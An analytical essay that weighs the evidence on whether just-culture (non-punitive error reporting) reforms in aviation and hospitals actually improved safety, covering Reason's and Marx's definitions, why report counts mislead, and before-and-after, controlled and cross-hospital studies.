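# Whether just-culture reforms measurably improved safety

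## What just culture is and how its success could be measured

Just culture is a policy of punishing reckless or malicious acts but not honest errors. Airlines, air traffic control services, railways and hospitals have adopted it, mainly so that staff will report errors and hazards they would otherwise keep to themselves. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, cites the physician Lucian Leape's testimony to a US Congressional subcommittee. Leape estimated that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors, and said that punishing people for mistakes was the greatest single obstacle to preventing them. Supporters of just culture expect it to make work safer because an organisation can fix only the hazards it knows about.

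### Origin and definition

Just culture is narrower than "no blame", a slogan that spread in the 1990s. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought the slogan an improvement on the punitive habits that came before it. But in his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information, he wrote that a no-blame policy failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly took dangerous risks, and gave managers no way to tell culpable acts from the rest. Reason had already argued in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that workers usually know who habitually bends the rules, are closest to the danger, and lose faith in managers who ignore the problem. A blanket amnesty can therefore weaken the trust its supporters hope to build.

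Reason set out just culture in a 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In GAIN's paraphrase, he described an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to supply safety information, and even rewarded for it, but also know where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He treated this as the precondition for a "reporting culture", and *Human error* (Reason, 2000) made the same argument to medical readers. The American Nurses Association, in *Just Culture*, credits David Marx's 2001 primer with the first use of the term, but it was in use several years earlier. Marx, an engineer and lawyer from aviation, worked out where the disciplinary line should fall in hospitals. He had been writing about that line in aircraft maintenance since at least 1997.

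The line between blameless and culpable errors is hard to draw. In one of Marx's scenarios, which Reason retold, a technician inspects an aircraft fuselage for cracks at night. He fetches a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, and still misses a crack. A second technician strolls underneath with a flashlight and misses the same crack. Neither man meant to miss it, but the second chose a way of working that made a miss much more likely. Reason added a third technician to show that breaking the rule does not by itself make someone culpable. This technician finds the stand broken and no strong lights available, with the aircraft about to leave, and decides that an inspection by flashlight is better than none. He breaks the same rule as the second man, but most of the fault lies with the company that left him without equipment.

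Marx's primer used four overlapping labels for conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. The scheme that hospitals later took up has three classes, and Marx described them in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient-safety site. Barger, Marella and Charney (2011), in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles*, give the written definitions together with the response that each class calls for:

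- **Human error** is an inadvertent slip, lapse or mistake. The manager consoles the person.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a choice that increases risk, where the person does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes that it is justified. The manager coaches the person.
- **Reckless behaviour** is a choice to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager disciplines the person.

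When the cause is human error or at-risk behaviour, the manager also has to examine the system around the person, because a badly designed form or an impossible workload will cause problems for the next employee too.

One of Marx's own examples shows how the same overdose can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the physician's behaviour. A physician means to prescribe 10 mg of a drug but writes 100 mg, and the patient receives the larger dose. If the extra zero was a slip, the physician made a human error, and the manager offers support and asks why nothing later in the process caught the overdose. If the physician skipped the dose check and relied on memory, as everyone on a busy ward had come to do, that is at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching and for finding out why staff had stopped using the check. If the physician knew they were drunk and kept prescribing, that is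 reckless behaviour, and discipline follows.

Marx wanted managers to judge the choice and ignore the outcome. This is probably the largest departure from ordinary practice, because people tend to blame someone more when the result is worse, which psychologists call severity bias. Marx found this bias written into policy at a Dallas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, an error that killed a patient added 70, and a nurse with more than 55 points in total could be dismissed. A sober, careful nurse could therefore lose her job over a single death, while an intoxicated nurse who had been lucky might get only 10 to 20 points.

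In the 2001 primer, Marx classed the slip from 10 mg to 100 mg as negligence, because the physician was unaware of the mistake but should have noticed it. He reported that most corporate disciplinary systems allowed punishment for negligence or anything worse. Organisations that wanted reports were raising the threshold for punishment to recklessness. Who decides that an act was reckless is still disputed, and EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022) lists "Who draws the line?" first among its main questions.

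### What organisations actually change

"Adopting just culture" can mean different reforms. The simplest is protected reporting, also called a non-punitive reporting programme, which shields people from discipline for errors or hazards that they report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System of 1976 was a forerunner. GAIN describes the protected reporting that Denmark introduced for aviation in the early 2000s. Under the law, an air traffic controller who reports an event within 72 hours gains immunity from penal and disciplinary measures, unless the event was an accident or involved deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. A controller who fails to report an incident commits an offence, as does an official who breaches the reporter's confidentiality.

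A culpability algorithm is a flowchart that managers use to classify an act and choose a response. In Reason's version, which GAIN reproduces, the manager first considers whether the person intended both the act and its consequences, then whether unauthorised substances were involved, and then whether the person knowingly violated procedures. The manager must check that those procedures were workable and correct before counting a violation against anyone. The next step is the substitution test, which considers whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. A history of unsafe acts at that point leads to retraining or counselling, but does not by itself establish guilt.

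Practitioners of restorative just culture ask who was hurt and what they need, instead of which rule someone broke and what penalty fits. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* (van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to researchers such as Leape and Sidney Dekker, who argue that retribution stops an organisation from learning and that the response to an incident should repair the damage and restore the well-being of everyone involved. It is still not a plain "no blame" policy. Some of the Dutch health workers interviewed for the study worried that a conversation that never points at an individual makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

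A good result for one of these reforms is weak evidence for the others, because they change different things. Protected reporting changes what happens to someone who files a report. An algorithm changes what happens to anyone involved in an event, whether or not they reported it, and may leave the reporting system unchanged. Restorative practice may mainly affect the distress of staff and patients. A hospital can say it has adopted "just culture" after introducing any of them, or after only holding a training day.

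### From less fear to less harm

All these reforms are based on roughly the same theory of how safety improves. Staff become less afraid of punishment, so they report more. The organisation has more reports to analyse and understands its hazards better. It then takes corrective action by changing equipment, procedures, staffing or training in response to what the reports revealed, and as a result, fewer people are harmed. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

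Staff may remain just as afraid, because an employer can promise not to discipline them but usually cannot promise that a patient will not sue or a regulator will not investigate. One health worker told van Baarle and colleagues that a sword of Damocles hung over every open conversation, because the report might go to the inspectorate and attract the interest of a medical court. Trust is also easily broken, and the Danish air traffic service concluded that a single breach of confidentiality could damage its whole system.

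People who are not afraid to report an event may still not do so, because they did not notice it, the form takes too long, or earlier reports got no reply. Even when reporting increases, the reports may be of the wrong kind. Marx described a typical sequence in which employees first report broken equipment, which carries no risk of retaliation, then each other's errors, then their own errors, and finally their own deliberate departures from procedure. Much of the useful information is in that last category. At one US airline, over half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly shortcuts that had become normal. A programme that protects only inadvertent acts gives people a reason to leave such shortcuts out of their reports.

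More reports can also make analysis worse. *Redesigned Incident Reporting Systems*, an article on critical incident reporting in health care, describes organisations that face overwhelming numbers of reports, many about mundane events. When protected reporting began in Denmark, the air traffic service set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists to handle the reports, and set a ten-week deadline for each investigative report. A hospital that lifts the threat of punishment without hiring anyone to read the reports may just build up a backlog.

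Corrective action needs money and authority that the people who analyse reports often lack. If a pump has a confusing keypad, a ward manager can retrain the nurses but cannot redesign the pump. A completed action also does not guarantee a safer workplace, since the fix may not work or may address a hazard that would have hurt few people. In an article on the slow progress of patient safety, Shojania (2013) found few effective interventions of any kind.

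The policy could also do harm, because the threat of punishment may make people more careful and removing it may make them less so. Marx acknowledged this concern, quoting the commentary to the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which argues that people who know they can be punished for inadvertent risk have an added motive to take care before acting. He replied that punishment deters only people who choose to take a risk, and nobody chooses a slip. This reply fits the misplaced zero better than the skipped dose check, because skipping a check is a choice. Marx also asked whether an organisation gains more from what people tell it than it loses in deterrence. He thought that experience outside medicine had settled this, and pointed to "tremendous reductions in adverse events" in aviation and in industrial injury prevention. But he cited no study for the reductions, and he attributed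 them jointly to milder discipline and to programmes that rewarded safe behaviour, so even if they occurred, we cannot tell what milder discipline achieved alone.

### Why a count of reports cannot settle it

The easiest thing to measure is the number of reports, and it is a poor guide to safety. The reason is an identity:

reports = events × reporting probability

A just-culture programme aims to raise the reporting probability, which is the share of events that someone reports. Events here are all errors and close calls, whether or not they are reported. A close call is an unsafe event or condition that could have caused harm but did not. The programme may or may not also change the number of events. The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the reporting probability, so a count of reports is not enough to work out either one.

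A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 events a year, and staff report 10% of them. It then introduces protected reporting, and a year later the number of reports is 240.

| | Events | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Afterwards, if safety improved | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| Afterwards, if safety got worse | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |

The two later rows describe opposite outcomes but produce the same count. If the reporting probability were 24%, 240 reports would mean that the number of events had not changed. A higher probability would mean fewer events, and a lower one more. To know which is true of the hospital, someone has to estimate the probability separately, using a count of events that does not come from the reports.

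In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of protected reporting, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN. Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the rise must have come from a higher probability of reporting. Reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most likely controllers had previously left two out of three unreported, but the count alone cannot exclude a real change in how often they occurred, in either direction. GAIN rightly warns that more reports do not mean less safety, but the counts do not justify its recommendation to treat any increase as a healthy sign.

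The share of reports that involve harm can also mislead. Suppose that 40 of the hospital's original 100 reports concerned injured patients, and that the extra 140 reports are all close calls. The share involving harm drops from 40% to about 17%, although the same number of patients were hurt.

The remedy is an independent harm measure, a count of harm that does not depend on anyone choosing to report it. Railways could count derailments. Hospitals could count deaths or use chart reviews, in which trained reviewers read a sample of patient records and count the injuries that care caused, reported or not. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (McCarthy, 2025) summarises two national chart reviews in Ireland, which found an adverse event in roughly one in eight acute hospital admissions, with little improvement between 2009 and 2015. Encouraging staff to report more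 could not have changed those figures directly, because the reviewers counted injuries from patient records.

Independent measures also have faults. Hospitals that look harder for a complication find more of it. *Public reporting and preventable harm*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes how this surveillance bias cast doubt on blood-clot rates as a measure of hospital quality. Deaths are harder to overlook, but hospitals differ in how sick their patients are. The usual correction is a ratio of actual to expected deaths. Shojania criticises this ratio for many reasons, including that it ignores how acutely ill patients are and varies with how a hospital codes its records. The definition of harm also changes, and McCarthy lists the steady widening of the term "patient safety event" among the reasons recorded events keep growing. The worst outcomes are often too rare to be informative. Reason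 noted that commercial aviation had stayed at around one fatal accident per million departures for 25 years, and that at such low rates year-to-year changes are more likely to be noise than evidence of anything. If a small airline halved its true risk, its accident record might not show the improvement for decades.

### Rival explanations for a fall in harm

An independent measure of harm may fall after a just-culture reform for reasons unrelated to the reform. Harm may already have been falling because of better drugs or newer trains, and comparing one year before with one year after would make the whole trend look like an effect of the reform. A longer run of earlier data would help reveal such a trend. Because the Irish figures are flat, a sudden local fall there would be more suggestive of a real effect than the same fall in a country where every hospital was improving.

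Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Organisations often reform after a bad year, and bad years are partly bad luck. A hospital might average 10 serious medication injuries a year, with chance alone moving the total between about 4 and 16. If the board brings in just culture after a year with 16, the best forecast for the following year would be 10, a fall of nearly 40%, even if the board had done nothing.

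Other reforms made at the same time can also obscure the effect of a just-culture policy. Managers who rewrite their disciplinary policy are usually worried about safety in general, and they may buy new equipment or add staff in the same year. The Danish air traffic service introduced legal immunity together with an extensive briefing campaign, a new investigation department and regular feedback to controllers, so its figures cannot show how many of the 980 reports were due to the immunity.

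A comparison site, meaning a similar workplace without the programme, helps with all of this because its record shows roughly what would have happened anyway. If harm falls by 30% at the reformed depot and by 25% at its neighbour, the programme accounts for at most the difference of five percentage points, and even that may be due to chance. But the two depots have to be a fair match. If managers picked the depot for reform because it had a terrible year, and the comparison depot had an ordinary one, regression to the mean will again make the programme look more effective than it was.

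## Before-and-after studies of incident reporting in hospitals

Hospitals usually receive more incident reports after they adopt a non-punitive policy, but it is much less clear that the policy caused the increase. Few of the studies have a comparison site, and most of the hospitals introduced a new form, training or feedback at the same time.

Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals*, searched the literature up to December 2018 and found seventeen studies that measured reporting before and after a programme meant to increase it. Reporting rose in all seventeen, but only one had a control group.

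### Counts of filed reports

Four of these studies come closest to testing a just-culture policy. Force and colleagues (2006) tried to build a non-punitive culture at a US community hospital and compared the twelve months before the programme with the twelve months after. Stump and colleagues (2000) introduced a non-punitive process for reporting medication problems at a US university hospital. Arabi and colleagues (2011) gave lectures on just culture to staff in a Saudi intensive care department. Abstoss, Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing medication error reporting rates while reducing harm*, combined four cultural changes with three system changes in an intensive care unit at a US children's hospital.

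All four hospitals changed much more than the threat of punishment. The community hospital introduced a new form, appointed a team to analyse the reports, held small-group sessions for nurses and pharmacists, and gave staff who used the new system a thank-you note and a gift card. The Saudi department set up a committee to review incident reports and a weekly forum to discuss them with staff. The children's hospital replaced a multi-page online form with one quick form and put up a poster tracking the days since the last error, which might have discouraged people from reporting the next one. The title of the paper by Abstoss and colleagues also claims a reduction in harm, but any of the seven changes could have caused it.

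Reporting rose more under a system that required names than under an anonymous one, the opposite of what we would expect if fear were the main obstacle. Stump and colleagues chose anonymous paper forms because someone could trace a web report, and monthly reports rose by about a third. Force and colleagues required staff to put their names on the form and get a team leader to sign it, because they thought anonymity would prevent useful follow-up. Reports rose fivefold, though the gift cards and lower starting point in that study may explain some of the difference.

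Reports rose just as steeply in programmes whose main feature was a new form or a course. Lehmann and colleagues (2007) introduced a paper form at a US university hospital, explained it to nurse managers, and gave certificates to the nursing unit that reported the most events. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department that built its own reporting system as part of a wider quality programme. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* evaluates a course for residents (doctors in specialist training), whose reports more than doubled and stayed at the higher level for another eight months.

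| Programme | Main changes | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force and colleagues | Non-punitive culture, new form, feedback, gift cards | 14.3 a month | 72.5 a month | 5.1 |
| Arabi and colleagues | Just-culture lectures, review committee, weekly forum | 27.4 a month | 95.4 a month | 3.5 |
| Stump and colleagues | Non-punitive process, anonymous pocket form, training | 23.7 a month | 31.4 a month | 1.3 |
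| Abstoss and colleagues | Four cultural and three system changes | 3.12 per 10,000 doses | 4.08 per 10,000 doses | 1.3 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | New paper form, training, certificates | 19 a month | 102 a month | 5.4 |
| Emergency department | Department's own reporting system | 81 in 2009 | 561 in 2012 | 6.9 |
| Residents' course | Safety training | 19 in eight months | 44 in eight months | 2.3 |

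These ratios are a poor guide to which programme worked best. The hospitals counted different things, and seven of the seventeen studies that Gleeson and colleagues reviewed did not define what staff were supposed to report. A hospital that starts with almost no reports can also have a very large ratio. One children's anaesthesia department went from 1.33 near-miss reports a month to 50 after it introduced a dedicated system.

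A single change can also make reporting both easier and less frightening, so it can be hard to tell which effect led staff to report more. *Medical error reporting software program development and its impact* (Unal and Intepeler, 2020) describes a 234% rise in the reporting rate for medication errors after an anonymous web system replaced written forms in a hospital's paediatric units. Staff may have found the web form quicker, or they may have felt safer because nobody could identify them.

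### What happened without a programme

Evans and colleagues (2007) ran the only controlled study in the review by Gleeson and colleagues, in Australian hospitals. They cut the reporting form from three pages to one, set up a free telephone line for staff to report incidents to a nurse, and provided a manual, newsletters and teaching sessions. Reports in the programme group rose from 82.8 to 189.6 per 10,000 occupied bed days (129%). In the control group, they rose from 54.5 to 101.0 (85%).

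If reports in the programme group had grown by the same percentage as in the control group, they would have reached about 153 without the programme, so the programme would account for about a third of the increase. If they had instead grown by the same number as in the control group, the programme would account for a little over half. Neither estimate is reliable, because the two groups differed from the start.

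A background rise of 85% is larger than the entire increase that either Stump or Abstoss and their colleagues recorded. But it is much smaller than a fivefold rise, so something in the programmes where reporting rose fivefold probably did make staff report more.

Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012) used a stricter standard of evidence in *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They accepted randomised trials, controlled before-and-after studies and interrupted time series, in which researchers take several counts before and after a change.

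Only four studies qualified for the review, and none was a randomised trial. Reporting rose significantly in the one controlled before-and-after study. It also rose significantly in one of the three time series, from nine months onwards, but not in the other two. The reviewers found methodological shortcomings in all four studies and could draw no conclusions for clinical practice. Cochrane's web summary of the review, *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, has a 2022 citation but the identifier of the 2012 version, so it is not an update.

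The Cochrane tally of two out of four is a much weaker record than the seventeen out of seventeen in the review by Gleeson and colleagues. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gleeson and colleagues counted any rise while the Cochrane tally includes only significant ones, and a short time series can miss a real effect. But hospitals also have less reason to publish studies of programmes that changed nothing, so the seventeen successes may overstate how often such programmes succeed. Gleeson and colleagues rated every study in their review as weak on confounders (other factors that could have produced the result) and concluded that hospitals had adopted these programmes without clear evidence that they worked.

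### Reporting measured by questionnaire

Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, tested a course explicitly about just culture at Ain Shams Specialized Hospital, an 800-bed hospital in Cairo. They trained all 70 head nurses in eight sessions of 90 to 120 minutes over a month, and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the course. The head nurses sorted cases into human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness, practised giving feedback without blame, and filled out mock incident reports. The study had no control group, and the researchers describe no change to the hospital's disciplinary rules.

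All the scores improved. The last column gives Cohen's d, which measures each change in units of standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

| Measure | Respondents | Before | After | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of just culture (out of 100) | Head nurses | 61.0 | 88.5 | 1.68 |
| Perception of just culture (27 to 189) | Head nurses | 72.7 | 111.2 | 1.97 |
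| Silent behaviour (9 to 45) | Staff nurses | 31.8 | 19.7 | 2.89 |
| Error reporting | Staff nurses | 13.37 | 17.60 | 1.90 |

The researchers measured "error reporting" with a questionnaire score and did not count the reports that nurses filed. The questionnaire covers attitudes, barriers, feedback and organisational support as well as how often nurses report. On the six items about frequency, where 1 means never, 2 occasionally and 3 always, the average rose from 1.45 to 2.30. According to the abstract, reporting also became more accurate, but none of the questionnaire's five parts measures accuracy.

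The nurses may well have reported more often, but their higher scores could have other explanations. At the first survey, the researchers stayed while nurses filled in the forms and collected them by hand. If they did the same at the second, nurses may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The hospital was also working to meet national accreditation requirements on patient safety, which could have improved the scores without the course. The researchers planned to repeat the tests immediately after the course and three months later, but published only one set of follow-up scores, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted.

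Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The effect sizes in the abstract, 1.3 for knowledge and 1.5 for the staff nurses' outcomes, do not match the tables. The breakdown of head nurses by knowledge level includes only 50 of the 70, and the effect sizes for head nurses fit the published test statistics only if the sample was 50. The five parts of the reporting score after the course add up to 16.60 instead of 17.60. The score also counts perceived barriers as one of its parts, so an improvement in barriers lowers the total. These problems do not reverse the direction of the results, but they make the exact effect sizes unreliable.

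Questionnaire results can also differ from reporting data. In the study of residents, stated intentions to report did not change after the course, although the number of reports they filed more than doubled. *Learning in radiation oncology* describes staff surveys before and after a department introduced a new reporting system. The share who believed the department had a no-blame culture rose from 83% to 92%. The share who had seen or suffered negative action because of a report went from 20% to 23%, about 15 people in each survey. That share could not have fallen quickly, because the question also covered earlier experiences. Even so, confidence in the policy grew without any sign that staff had seen less punishment.

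Kumah (2025), in *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, argues in favour of just culture and writes that hospitals whose reporting increased significantly after they adopted it often credit strong leadership, thorough training and consistent policies. But the article is a perspective based on a non-systematic search, and its support for this claim is thin. The five works cited for it are two of Kumah's own articles on the quality of health care, a review of how well a safety-culture survey performs as a measuring instrument, a questionnaire study of nurses' views on teamwork, and a review of how often adverse events occur in hospitals. None of the titles describes a before-and-after evaluation of a just-culture programme.

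Kumah acknowledges that critics doubt whether such programmes lead to fair treatment or real cultural change, and calls for standard ways to measure them. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review of 44 studies, found the same gap in measurement. None of the studies tracked the actual frequency of reporting over time as a main outcome of how an organisation responded to incidents.

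### Why better-led units recorded more errors

A 1996 study by Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson gave a reason to doubt that an increase in error reports means care is getting worse. She studied eight units at two urban teaching hospitals and expected the better-led units to have fewer medication errors, but they had more, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper of the same name.

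Trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in the units. They read patient charts, visited the wards every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had injured patients or could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed staff about their managers and teams, and 159 of 289 replied. Units where staff rated their nurse manager highly for coaching tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A value of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean both measures put the units in the same order. Ratings of working relationships and of the unit's performance had almost identical correlations with error rates.

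Edmondson concluded that staff in well-led units were more willing to disclose their errors. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone volunteered them, and 0.31 with errors that also turned up in chart review. With eight units, the second correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. Drug injuries that involved no error, such as a first allergic reaction, showed no relationship with leadership. If well-led units had sicker patients or investigators who looked harder, those injuries should probably have been more common there too.

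A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one clear outlier. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. It quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who said she was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

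This is good evidence that error counts partly measure openness, but with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey questions that addressed fear most directly also gave weaker results. Detected errors correlated at 0.55 with staff's willingness to report and at 0.44 with their belief that the unit did not hold mistakes against them, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light.

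She also did not show that open units were safer. Safer units should have had fewer errors in the charts, but the correlation between openness and those errors was slightly positive. Because she compared units over a single period, her results cannot show that a manager who became less punitive would receive more reports.

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that this openness was a property of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. If so, a hospital-wide policy may do little on a ward whose manager still humiliates people. This is a good reason to train head nurses, as Badran and colleagues did, but only counting the reports filed on each ward could show whether the training worked.

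### What a rise in reports can show

A large rise in reports can show that staff had previously left many events unreported, as it did in Danish air traffic control. If the community hospital studied by Force and colleagues had as many medication errors after the programme as before, staff had previously been reporting at most a fifth of them. But the new form and the training may have broadened what staff counted as an error, which could account for some of the extra reports.

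A smaller rise is harder to interpret. The number of reports depends on how many events happen and how likely staff are to report them, so an increase of a third could come from more candour, more errors or both. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a literature review, includes a three-year safety programme at a US community hospital that drew on just culture. Event reports and hotline calls rose significantly, and the review also lists an increase in the rate of serious medication events. Staff may have become more willing to report these events, or more of them may have happened.

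Even a large rise in incident reports does not show that patients are safer. The team behind the emergency department's reporting system thought its sevenfold rise reflected a better safety culture, but said the effect on patients was very difficult to assess. In the railway trials, the site with the most reports showed no gain in safety.

MedPath's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, an entry in a trial registry, describes a study designed to measure reporting and harm separately in 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The researchers planned to compare a new reporting process with the hospital's existing one. Their aims included raising nurses' reporting rate for high-priority medication incidents and lowering the rate of such incidents, including those that harm patients. But the trial concerns feedback and engagement, so even a clear success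 would reveal little about the effect of reducing punishment.

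## Comparisons between hospitals and national records of patient harm

A 2018 comparison of 270 US hospitals found that those that said they had adopted just culture did no better on public measures of safety than those that said they had not, but it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Other researchers have compared hospitals by the culture that staff describe in surveys, or by the number of incidents that staff report, but neither is a good measure of a hospital's policy on punishment.

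### Adopters and non-adopters in the United States

In *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, Edwards (2018) surveyed hospitals about just culture and about clinical peer review, in which clinicians judge the quality of care in a colleague's cases. He also used quality ratings from Hospital Compare, a US government website for the public, and results from the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a staff questionnaire from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

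Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018) describes a survey sent to 457 hospitals. Of the 270 that replied, 211 (78%) said they had adopted just culture. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* reports that, when an informant at each hospital rated its impact, more than half thought it had done some good and 27% saw no apparent effect.

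The public ratings did not support the informants' optimism. Edwards found no correlations between just culture and published safety measures "beyond what might be expected by chance alone" (quoted in Physician's Weekly, 2018). The qualification about chance matters because he tested many measures, and a researcher who tests 40 irrelevant measures at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two to look significant.

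Adopters and non-adopters also had equally effective peer review. Peer review was somewhat better at the 33 hospitals whose informants rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive. But the informants probably described just culture and peer review in the same survey, so the link could have arisen because some of them viewed their hospital favorably and rated both highly.

Self-reports were among the top three sources of cases for peer review in only 25 hospitals, and Edwards found no association between this and just culture either. Self-reports should have become a leading source if just culture had made clinicians much more willing to admit their errors. This is only indirect evidence of that willingness, because staff may report their errors to the hospital's incident-reporting system and never to a peer review committee.

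Edwards also found no real gain in nonpunitive response to error, the survey score for how far staff believe that errors are not held against them. The national average had risen only slightly since 2007, to about 45%. HealthExec attributes this result to the adopting hospitals, but Lean Blog notes that the survey appears to cover hospitals in general. Most hospitals are adopters, though, so a large gain among them would have raised the national average. If 78% of hospitals had raised their score by 10 points and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have risen by nearly 8 points. Adopters therefore probably gained little, unless many of them had made their gains before 2007.

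These results are disappointing for supporters, but the comparison of safety ratings was a weak test of the policy because the hospitals decided for themselves whether they counted as adopters. When Edwards spoke to some of them afterwards, he was told that just culture was a stand-alone programme at one and a set of principles for nurses at another. Senior leaders at one hospital resisted it because they did not believe that the clinical outcome should dictate the response. Just culture rests on the same belief, so they apparently already agreed with the policy. A hospital may also call itself an adopter without having updated its written rules. When Barger and colleagues checked ten Pennsylvania hospitals' documents against just-culture principles, only one hospital scored well.

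Comparisons between hospitals understate any benefit of a just culture when some hospitals claim to have one but don't practise it. Suppose that a just culture cuts harm by 10%, but only half of the hospitals that claim to have one practise it. Harm across all the hospitals making the claim would then be only 5% lower on average. The gap would narrow further if some of the other hospitals practised a just culture without calling it that.

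Edwards also had only 59 hospitals that had not adopted the policy to compare with the 211 that had. With groups of those sizes, he had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If 16% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days at the average hospital, and the standard deviation between hospitals were 2 percentage points, that would mean a death rate 0.8 points lower among adopters, or one fewer death for every 125 patients. If adopters' true death rate were only 0.4 points lower, he would have missed the difference about three times in four.

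The data also come from a single period, so Edwards could not tell whether hospitals improved after adopting just culture. A hospital may adopt the policy because its safety record is poor. If the policy raised it to the level of its neighbours, the comparison would show no difference. The opposite bias is also possible, because well-run hospitals may be more likely to adopt popular safety programmes. That would have made just culture look more effective than it was.

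The outcome measures are also coarse. A public rating of a whole hospital combines many kinds of care, so fixing a confusing drug label after a nurse reports it could prevent injuries without changing the rating.

Edwards advised hospital leaders to be "cautious about the Just Culture model" without proof that it works. His evidence supports that advice, but not his stronger claim that US hospitals have "perfected a system for casting blame". Mark Graban, the management consultant who writes Lean Blog, concluded instead that hospitals where blame persists have not really adopted just culture. He may be right about many of them, but supporters who use this defence have to define adoption in advance by what managers do. Otherwise, they could explain away any bad result.

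### Safety-culture scores and patient outcomes

A much larger body of research compares patient outcomes with staff surveys of safety culture. The AHRQ survey covers twelve aspects of culture, including teamwork, staffing, management support and nonpunitive response to error. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, reviewed 34 studies that compared scores from such surveys with rates of adverse events. Better scores were associated with lower rates in 76% of the studies.

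That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study could count as supportive even if only some of its culture scores were linked to only some of the harms it measured. Many of the studies also tested a large number of combinations. In a Chinese study of seven hospitals, for example, researchers had 12 culture scores and 7 types of adverse event, giving 84 possible pairs. Chance alone would make about four of them statistically significant. The review lists twelve, so there was probably some real pattern, but any one of the twelve could easily be due to chance.

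Some of the outcome measures also came from hospital staff, so they may not be fully independent of the culture scores. In 21% of the studies, nurses estimated how often adverse events had happened, and in another 18%, staff reported the events as they occurred. A nurse who is unhappy at work may give the hospital a low culture score and also remember more adverse events, which would make the two appear related even if patients were equally safe everywhere. Staff reports could be biased in the opposite direction, because staff report more events in an open culture.

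Mardon and colleagues (2010), one of the studies in the review, avoided this problem by using hospital records. They compared the AHRQ survey results of 179 US hospitals with an index of eight complications, including transfusion reactions and objects left in the body during surgery. After adjusting for hospital size and ownership, they found that seven of the 15 culture variables they tested were significantly linked to fewer complications. A hospital that scored one standard deviation better on one of those seven was between 0.15 and 0.41 standard deviations better on the index.

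These effects are moderate, and the effects for nearly all the other variables were in the same direction. But the complications data came from 2005 and most of the survey data from 2005 and 2006, so in some hospitals the complications came before the survey. Staff may have rated their hospital's culture highly because they had seen few patients come to harm. Vikan and colleagues also do not list nonpunitive response to error among the scores significantly linked to the index.

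*Safety Culture and Mortality after Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Shahian, Liu and colleagues, 2017) examined heart-attack deaths, a harder outcome to miscount, and found no significant association between them and any measure of culture. The study matched 257 AHRQ surveys from 171 US hospitals with the records of 19,357 heart-attack admissions between 2008 and 2013, and adjusted for the patients' condition and the hospital's size and teaching status. The patients were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They were 79 years old on average, and about 16% died within 30 days, according to Harvard Medical School.

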